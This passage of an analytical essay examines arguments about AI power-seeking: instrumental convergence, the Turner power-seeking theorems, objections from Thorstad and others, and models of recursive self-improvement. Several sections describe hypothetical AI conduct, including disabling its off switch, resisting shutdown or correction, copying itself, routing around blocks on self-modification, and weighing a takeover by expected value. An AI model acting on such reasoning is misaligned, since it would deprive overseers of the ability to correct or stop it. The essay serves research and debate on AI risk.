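Rudimentary AI systems have already learned to use resources in this way. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away, though their only use for it was to keep it from the seekers.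 Resource-seeking can therefore arise without a direct reward, but the world was very simple and the experimenters were not trying to discourage it.

Omohundro also argued that powerful systems would tend to make their goals consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a place it prefers. Starting in Memphis, it will pay to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, losing $30 in the process. Omohundro thought that competition in economies and in nature tends to remove such weaknesses, because rivals profit from them. Bostrom replied in effect that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such rivals has little reason to become perfectly consistent.

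Omohundro remarked that a collective agent often behaves irrationally as a whole because its parts, though each rational, conflict with one another. A company's sales department may promise fast delivery to win orders while its factory cuts overtime to save money, and the company then loses customers over late deliveries.

According to Bostrom, an aim may conflict with human survival only in some situations. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people while that helps it calculate more digits. But it would destroy humanity if it predicted that doing so would yield more. Its earlier cooperation would therefore be poor evidence that it was safe.

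Developers don't want AI systems to have such aims, so the argument also needs an account of how the systems could acquire them. Designers might reward the wrong thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. A system could also learn the wrong goal, like the imagined maze program that looked for red things instead of doors. In a real case, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

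Thorstad thinks these examples fall far short of what the argument needs. The program with the keys was very simple, and systems that have learned from a much wider range of situations should make fewer such mistakes. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused to give people tumours because doing so would cause unnecessary harm. Carlsmith had already argued that a system must also pursue what people want, and that understanding it is not the main difficulty. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the request, but weaker evidence of how an AI agent would behave if it could run the trials.

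### Correction and rivals

A robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off. Scientific American published an argument, based on this example, that a machine could have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct. Omohundro argued similarly that if designers blocked a system from changing its own code, it would treat the block as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do what it could not. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, adds that a system could protect itself by spreading copies of itself over many places.

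An optimiser does not necessarily resist correction. Carlsmith suggests a system could shut itself down, or ask people for guidance, when it meets a situation its designers did not intend it to handle. He also thinks instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, because a system might plan well towards a bad objective without ever considering plans that involve seeking power. He suspects this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to overlook useful options it could recognise.

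Strong rivals make a takeover by an AI system less likely to succeed, which also weakens the system's motive to attempt one. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how the expected value of cooperating compares with that of conflict. For example, suppose an AI values complete control at 100, a share of the benefits from cooperation at 20 and a failed takeover at 0. If a takeover has a 10% chance of success, its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so cooperating is better. A takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 20%.

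Bostrom accepted a similar limit. His most dramatic predictions concern a "singleton", his term for a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, which might spread through space and gather resources without limit. An agent competing with others of similar power might not find this worthwhile, especially if they had already taken the resources. He added that strategic considerations complicate such cases in ways nobody yet fully understands.

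The table compares what these writers require. Muehlhauser and Salamon are not in it because they were defining intelligence, which bears mainly on competence.

| Criterion | Omohundro | Bostrom | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad competence beyond people's | Only "sufficiently powerful" | Yes, in his main case | Less. Some tasks that bring power are enough. |
| Planning with a model of the world | Yes. It must foresee some effects of its actions. | Yes. This is most of what he means by intelligence. | Yes, with strategic awareness |
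| An aim in conflict with human survival | No. An aim such as winning at chess may lead to conflict. | No hostile aim. Many aims could conflict with survival in some situations. | Objectives that lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend |
| Pursuit of resources and self-preservation | Predicts it | Predicts it, with exceptions | Predicts it by default |
| Resistance to correction | Predicts it | Predicts it, with exceptions | Predicts it by default |
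| No rival able to stop it | Does not require it | Requires it for unlimited expansion | No single winner needed. Many systems together could disempower people. |

All three treat the pursuit of resources and resistance to correction as likely results of planning towards an aim. It is often unclear whether a collective plans, so it makes sense to check for these behaviours directly. A firm that buys its competitors is gathering resources, whether or not it has a mind.

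### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represented the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

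They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they took many possible reward functions, worked out how well the agent could do under each one, and averaged the results:

power of a state = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best total reward starting from the state − reward for the state itself)

The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front turns the total into roughly the reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a state that the agent can never leave, power is 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

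A case with three outcomes illustrates the main result, which compares actions. Suppose shutting down leads to outcome A, and staying on lets an agent choose between outcomes B and C. There are six ways to rank the outcomes from best to worst: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Shutting down is best only under the first two, so staying on is best under the other four.

The proof relies on symmetry. Shutting down is best under the ranking ABC. Swapping A and B gives BAC, and swapping A and C gives CBA, and staying on is best under both. The same swaps turn ACB into BCA and CAB. Each ranking that favours shutting down therefore corresponds to two that favour staying on. In general, if staying on leads to a choice of n outcomes and shutting down leads to one, staying on is best under n/(n + 1) of the rankings.

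Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a large class of environments. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some more. Then, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the action with more options. Many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have this structure.

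The discount rate also matters. In one of their examples, an agent can go left towards fewer options or right towards more. If it cares only about the next step, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either direction. It has a reason to keep more options open only if it gives some weight to later rewards.

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened these results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They considered a small world with four states in which an agent could remain forever, one of which represented shutdown. Avoiding shutdown was best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements, which matches n/(n + 1) with n = 3. They also suggested that, in the video game *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for the player to die immediately.

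Their more important change was to drop the assumption that the agent always finds the best policy, which no real system does. They assumed instead that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. This condition is more specific than Flint's retargetability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, describes this change as moving from optimal policies to learned, real-world ones.

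In the three-outcome case, suppose an imperfect agent picks its favourite outcome 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. It shuts down 60% of the time if A is its favourite, and stays on 80% of the time if B or C is. It is therefore still more likely to stay on than to shut down under 4 of the 6 rankings. The result does not apply to a machine that always shuts down at six o'clock however it ranks the outcomes, because that machine is not retargetable.

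### Would the theorems apply to a firm or a market?

The later theorem does not require a mind, so it might apply to a company. For a company, shutting down could mean closing and returning its money to its owners. The theorem would then apply only if staying open led to more of the outcomes that the company chooses among. This often seems true, since a company that makes cars could switch to lorries or scooters, and could still close later. But closing might give the owners more options even if it reduced the company's, because they could do many things with the money.

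The company would also have to be retargetable, meaning that some setting, such as the owners' instructions or the managers' bonuses, could redirect it from closing to each of the other outcomes. A company that keeps making the same product whatever its owners want would not qualify. A company that plans only for the next quarter might have little reason to keep options open.

Even then, the theorem counts possible goals without showing which ones companies have. Most companies' owners want profit, and researchers can directly study what a company must do to make a profit, so there is little need to count the goals its owners might have had.

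Markets are harder to fit into the theorem. If buyers come to prefer tea to coffee, the market supplies more tea, so their tastes are a kind of setting that redirects it. It is less clear what it would mean for a market to be able to select its own shutdown. An arms race may fit even less well, because it can go on even if every state involved would prefer it to stop. If no change in what the states want would redirect the race, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to seek power, and any danger must come from something else.

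### Objections to the theorems and to instrumental convergence

Even if a large share of possible goals would lead to power-seeking, a trained system is not necessarily likely to seek power, because engineers do not pick reward functions at random. Carlsmith notes that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that engineers can observe. Making a forecast from the theorems therefore requires some knowledge of which goals training produces. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

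The count also depends on which outcomes the model includes. The three-outcome case had only one outcome for shutting down, which assumes that the agent has nothing further to choose once it gives up control. Suppose instead that the agent can leave different instructions before it shuts down, and cares about what people do with them. If there are three ways to shut down and two ways to stay on, there are 120 rankings of the five outcomes, and staying on is best in only 48.

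In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency to pursue the other things on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the tendencies he did find lend at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. One reply is that money and computing power usually give an agent more choices later, but this claim needs evidence about what resources can do in particular circumstances.

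Thorstad argues that even a successful theorem about keeping options open would not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. In the three-outcome case, for example, "staying on" would include both a robot that keeps watering the garden and one that locks its owners out of the house. Defenders can reply that the theorem was only meant to show that agents with unknown goals tend to keep their options open, but that is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad is attacking.

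Another objection is that people are intelligent planners and mostly don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that they have little chance of success, that laws and other people restrain them, and that many forms of power-seeking would violate their ethics. People do seek power when it is easy and safe to get. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An agent's surroundings therefore help explain whether it seeks power, which is a good reason to have a separate criterion about rivals.

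Critics have also said that humans seek power only because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that engineers, unlike evolution, could try to produce agents that avoid seeking power, and that this may not be very hard.

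*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's chess robot example. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of chess positions it searches, so extra computing power would not lead it to steal computers. This is a good objection to the claim that any sufficiently powerful optimiser will seek resources. It is weaker against a robot whose model includes electricity, money and its own off switch, and Carlsmith limits his argument to systems of that kind by requiring strategic awareness.

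### Is agency essential?

The criterion of planning with a model of the world comes close to requiring an agent. Some people think this is a mistake and that the danger comes from optimisation itself. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a hypothetical language model that only predicts text and has no aims. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips. A very effective answer might be a program that repeatedly calls the model for further steps and carries them out. If the user runs the program, the program and model together behave like an agent, although the user asked only for advice. On this view, agents are one form the danger takes, and a search for extremely effective answers can produce them without anyone intending it.

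The story depends on the model giving an extremely effective answer. A model that has learned to imitate people might suggest ordering the paperclips from a shop. A critic could also object that the harm begins only when someone runs the program, and that the program and the model together do plan. In that case, the story shows how an agent could arise unexpectedly, not that a system could be dangerous without being an agent. Veedrac's defenders can answer that the model is still a reason to worry, since it would have counted as safe under a rule that applied only to agents.

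Carlsmith's definition of planning separates these stages. A model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one does not count as a planner unless it chooses its output to promote its own objectives. But he allows that interacting parts could unexpectedly start to behave like an agent.

Carlsmith considers an argument that does not rely on agency. Suppose a system brings about a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex situations, then meets a new situation in which seeking power would help bring about that outcome. If its past behaviour carries over, we should expect it to seek power there. It is hard to know whether the behaviour will carry over, particularly if the system's training rewarded it for getting results without visibly seeking power. Carlsmith is open to this argument but finds it stronger when it assumes that the system has learned to plan.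 A planner with a good enough model can work out that power would be useful in a situation it has never met.

Carlsmith uses agency mainly as a reason to expect certain behaviour. One can describe a catastrophe without mentioning agents, but must then find another explanation for why a system would keep gaining power and overcome attempts to stop it. Pathogens show that other explanations are possible, since they spread and evolve drug resistance without planning. Carlsmith calls them a closer analogy than nuclear waste for a power-seeking AI, but thinks they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

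The disagreement affects where to look for danger in a collective. If Veedrac is right, a market could be dangerous because it selects very strongly for some outcome, even if nothing in it plans for that outcome. If planning is essential, one must first either show that treating the market as a planner helps predict what it will do, or find the planners among its firms and people.

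## When is self-improvement dangerous rather than ordinary growth?

None of the six criteria in the previous section requires a system to improve itself, but self-improvement matters because it could lead a system to meet them. If a system kept using its abilities to gain more ability, the people and institutions that could once have stopped it might no longer be able to.

Plenty of harmless things improve themselves. A bakery that spends its profits on a better oven can bake more bread and then buy another oven. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, report that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Some apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help to build better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves without human help.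 Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include gains that quickly taper off.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) deliberately defines self-improvement loosely. A system counts as improving itself if it rewrites its own code, builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more time on servers, all of which companies already do. Yudkowsky distrusted stricter definitions because someone can choose one that makes self-improvement impossible and then conclude that AI is safe. If a program worked on its own code for a week and could then solve a major scientific problem, he thought, a definition that excluded it would be wrong. Such a loose definition doesn't separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. In Yudkowsky's account, the danger depends on how much further improvement each gain produces.

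### From Good's machine to the nuclear pile

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. He called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The word "unquestionably" depends on an unstated assumption about the size of the improvements. If they kept shrinking, each machine could design a better one without causing an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers made the assumption explicit in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability after ten generations is about 2.6 times what it was. If the gains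 are instead 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Yudkowsky called the quantity at issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gains from using its improved thinking to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, though he denied that he was arguing by analogy. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

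Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. He had time to do so because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, as the fission fragments decayed. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the danger depended on how long each round of fission took as well as on how much it multiplied the neutrons.

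Yudkowsky sketched what different values of k might mean for AI:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Returns might grow only as the logarithm of the effort. Using logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work would bring a gain of 3, and adding those 3 units to the next round would raise the gain only to about 3.001.
- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react.
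- With k well above 1 and short rounds, there is an "intelligence explosion". An AI improves its own software or acquires far more hardware within a short time, before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

He also pointed out a difference between AI and uranium. The bricks in a uranium pile don't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod, but a rational "agency", a word he chose to include well-coordinated groups, would look for a way around an obstacle to its growth. Feedback alone can therefore explain growth, but not resistance to being stopped.

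### A simple model of growth

Bostrom framed the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals the optimisation power applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Optimisation power here means the amount of skilled effort going into the improvement, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits.

One can turn this ratio into a simple model. Let I be the system's capability, starting at 1, and suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that the effort is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows at a rate proportional to I. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, because each improvement is harder than the last, the rate is proportional to I^0.5. If recalcitrance falls in the same way, because each improvement makes the next one easier, the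 rate is proportional to I^1.5. All of these are cases of one equation:

dI/dt = I^p

The solutions are I = (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, I = e^t for p = 1 and I = 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | Grows without limit as t approaches 2 |

The system improves itself in every column, so self-improvement alone does not imply explosive growth. The columns differ in their percentage growth rate, which is proportional to I^(p − 1). This rate falls as capability rises when p is below 1, stays constant when p = 1 and rises when p is above 1. The difference is hard to see early on, because the capabilities at time 0.5 are within about 15% of each other and nobody can measure the capability of an AI system or a company very precisely.

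The exponent also determines what happens to a small lead. Suppose one system starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1. With p = 1, the first system stays 10% ahead forever. With p = 0.5, its lead shrinks to about 5% by time 1.8. With p = 1.5, it reaches about 350 by then, while its rival reaches 100. This connects self-improvement to the criterion about rivals, because competitors can keep each other in check only while their capabilities stay nearly equal.

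Nothing real grows without limit, so in the last column the model must stop applying before time 2. The model also doesn't specify whether a unit of time is a day or a century. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but which nobody would call a wealth explosion. A system with p = 0.5 could be more dangerous than one with p = 1.5 if it started far ahead or went through each round of improvement much faster. Neither exponent determines the system's goals, and Yudkowsky thought that whether an AI's rise to great power was good or bad would depend strictly on those.

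### The economy as a self-improving system

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether one AI could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, collected their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky attributes roughly the following view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it was fair.

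The world economy is already full of clever agents who make discoveries, invent tools and reinvest what they earn. It has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, which suggests a k only slightly above 1. Moving some of the thinking from brains to computers is no reason to expect a change. Any one AI would be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so most of the AI's improvements would come from outside it. AI would speed up growth gradually as it took over more of the world's work.

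This is an argument against a sudden explosion in one place, but Hanson still expected the economy to double in somewhere between a month and a year. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. That growth could be dangerous if people had no say in where it went, even though it was exponential and belonged to no one.

Yudkowsky replied that the economy has never been able to reinvest the proceeds of farming, science and computing in larger brains or faster neurons. In his example, researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves start running on those computers. The next doubling takes them 9 months, the one after that 4.5 months, and the speed becomes infinite after 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months. He did not believe the 36-month figure, but he did think that faster researchers would make faster progress.

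He gave a separate reason why no country has kept pulling further ahead of the rest. Knowledge crosses borders, so a poorer country can import discoveries cheaply and catch up. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%. By contrast, the ancestors of humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to the chimpanzee population. Whether a self-improving system leaves its rivals behind may therefore depend on how easily its improvements spread to them.

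These replies weaken the inference from past economic growth to the growth of AI, but they don't establish that the returns would be large. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating one historical curve as the model for everything. For example, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in the ratings of chess programs, but humans seem to get more than four times the practical benefit from having about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees.

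### Does science explode?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, used science as his main example of a self-improving system that does not explode. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that scientific progress is linear. Scientists use past results in new research, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, but progress has not sped up to match. He concluded that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

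Chollet developed the argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* lists its main conclusions. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. Most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, which has been improving itself for a long time. Self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so their improvement tends to be linear or to level off. In a later podcast, Chollet said that no system exists in isolation, and that improving one part turns some other part into the bottleneck. For example, a laboratory that buys a machine to analyse samples a hundred times faster will soon be waiting for people to collect samples.

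Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but thought Chollet had misdescribed science. In his view, scientific progress has been accelerating because people use it to make more progress. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak expects better tools to drive this more than simulated geniuses will. He also accepts that there is a real chance people will create a technology that destroys them, and sees no need to think of that technology as a new species.

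Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Yudkowsky notes that the number of scientific papers has doubled about every 27 years, but doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that exponentially more investment in science has produced roughly constant progress each year, which is close to Chollet's view. Yudkowsky attributes this to social factors that dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. If he is right, the limit comes partly from how people work together and need not apply to a single AI, though it might still apply to a million AI systems that have to coordinate.

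CITP points out that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen almost linearly for over 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like this, with the speed of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time t grows roughly as t × log t, which is barely faster than linear growth. CITP puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't claim to know that machine design works this way.

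However, the straight line depends on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above another expects to win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A program that gains 100 points at regular intervals is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether an improvement counts as explosive depends on which scale matters for danger. For a system that might break into computers or win a war, the odds seem at least as relevant as the rating.

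In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that he would no longer make self-improvement the central idea. He preferred to ask about "capability gain", meaning how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Self-improvement is only one contributor to that growth. Under this broader criterion, a system that became much more powerful because its owners bought it more computers would raise the same worry as one that rewrote its own code.

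### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will then go through a long period of accelerating growth, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Many defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume growth closer to that in the last column of the table. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs very strong evidence, and should be given a low probability until someone provides that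 evidence.

He adds that fast growth often stops. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who measured only the early growth would have had good evidence that it was accelerating, but none about how long that would last.

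His other main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the computer industry's research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips on schedule by spending vastly more on labour and equipment.

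The chip example supports both sides. Each researcher achieved much less over time, yet chips improved exponentially because the industry could add researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better AI systems might supply that extra research effort themselves, and that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

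Thorstad's case is strongest against long intelligence explosions that make machines thousands of times as intelligent as people. It is less reassuring about the risk of disaster, which might require much less growth. A temporary acceleration could be enough if it gave one company or country a decisive lead, or if it lasted until people could no longer correct the system.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

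In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the phrase "self-improvement". Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps getting faster even if people add no more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time.

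Their test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. In the simple model above, the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to capability is p, so the dividing line is again 1. Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into a chain in which more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which produce more capable models, which add to research effort. Multiplying the elasticities along the chain gives the strength of the loop.

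- From research effort to algorithms, they use a value of 1. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled per year, so a given percentage increase in effort has gone with an equal percentage increase in efficiency.
- From algorithms to capability, they use about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, and treat each extra point as an equal percentage gain.
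- From capability to research effort, there is almost no evidence. For the product to exceed 1, this value must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

They then roughly compare this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below 15%, so on these figures AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

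Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would make the true value lower still. But the current value could also be higher than 9%, because that figure is an average and they expect the value to be rising. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 17% a point on the same scale. The threshold could also be lower. They list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% average. The result is therefore useful for organising future measurements, but it is poor evidence that the feedback is safely weak.

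Even feedback above the threshold might produce only a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost £1 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from £2 million to £1.01 million, and further improvement to the cheap stage saves almost nothing. This is a numerical example of Chollet's bottleneck. AI might also improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at the messier tasks that matter to the wider economy. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current AI agents to robots that help to pick apples, and cites several observers who think the agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. Whitfill and Cunningham nevertheless don't think the evidence for any of these possible bottlenecks is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid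 acceleration.

The model also has a financial loop. More capable AI earns more, the earnings buy computers and data, and these make the AI more capable. The bakery has the same loop, though the return on AI may be much higher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "earnings" can mean a whole country's output or a single company's revenue, and that the company version is plainly happening already. If this loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate without any AI working on AI research.

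### Who or what is improving?

In these models, the thing that improves is often a laboratory, with its staff, computers and AI systems, more than a program that edits itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, says so explicitly. He treats self-improvement as a property of a research system that may include human researchers, and gives it a reproduction number like that of a disease:

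reproduction number = (possible gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The possible gain is how much an improvement in AI would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The share that gets through is lower when ideas fail tests or wait months for approval. If the possible gain is 3, half of it gets through, and research gets harder at a rate of 2, the number is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the effects of each improvement die away. If the laboratory reorganises its testing so that 90% gets through, the number rises to 1.35, and improvements start to multiply. A change in how the laboratory is run could therefore push the system over the threshold even if its AI is no cleverer than before.

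Burtsev separates this number from the speed of progress. In his basic model, doubling the money and effort speeds up progress but leaves the number the same. So a laboratory can progress quickly while its number is below 1, and can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The number can also fall again as the remaining problems get harder. His numerical examples use assumed values, as he says, but the distinction does not depend on them.

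AI companies have set thresholds for self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it is a better AI research scientist than any human, or if, for several months running, it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic has used a test of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress on a sustained basis.

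Most of these wordings describe the output of a company in which people and models work together, and they mainly measure speed. A laboratory could double its pace once and then stay at that pace, with feedback well below the level needed for acceleration. The thresholds may still be sensible, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that if systems could fully build their own successors, the ways people secure, monitor and shape them would matter much more. But a test for dangerous self-improvement also needs to measure whether each gain makes the next one larger.

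The 2022 idea of a "fully general tech company" sets a threshold for the company itself, which must be able to become a world leader in almost any industry within about a year of its board and chief executive deciding to. A company can meet this threshold without using the ability, but not if its employees would refuse to carry out the decision. It might do so before or after anyone builds an AI that can do everything a person can.

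This criterion is about breadth of ability and does not mention self-improvement. It is also hard to apply. A rich company could become a leader in coal mining by buying mining companies, which would be evidence of its wealth more than of a new kind of power. Some advantages in mining, such as good relations with the government that issues permits, may also take more than a year to acquire, however capable the company's software is. Still, the criterion describes a collective that could be broadly competent while people make the final decisions.

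The improving system can also be larger than a single company. Suppose two laboratories share some of their discoveries, and each improvement in one leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement in the same laboratory and 0.5 in the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, since an improvement of 1 would lead to 0.6, then 0.36. With sharing, the combined improvement goes from 1 to 1.1, then 1.21, and keeps growing. Burtsev proves the general result for networks of this kind. In one of his illustrative scenarios, three organisations that share a great deal, but could not sustain an acceleration alone, go from human-level AI to a much more powerful kind in 2.8 years, while three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years despite putting in more effort.

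If that is right, inspecting each laboratory for dangerous feedback could miss feedback that exists only between laboratories. Nobody would have to direct the network or want the acceleration. Reducing what the laboratories share could stop it, but they may share through published papers, common software and staff who change jobs, and nobody is able to shut those off.

Yudkowsky considered an extreme version of this, although he thought it less likely than one AI pulling ahead. In it, many AI systems trade improvements extensively without global coordination, and none can grow explosively by itself. He warned that this economy might leave people out, because a thinking method that one AI sells to another cannot easily be installed in a human brain. People could end up like the citizens of a poor country that no investment can enter. The growth would then be dangerous because people could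 not share in it, even if no AI had pulled ahead of the others.

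## When does a group count as one agent?

A network of AI laboratories might speed up its own progress without anyone directing it. People readily say that a single laboratory wants something, because it has a director, a budget and plans, but they are less sure whether the network does. Deciding whether a collective lacks an agent requires a test for agency that does not assume the agent is a person or a computer program.

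### Beliefs, goals and actions

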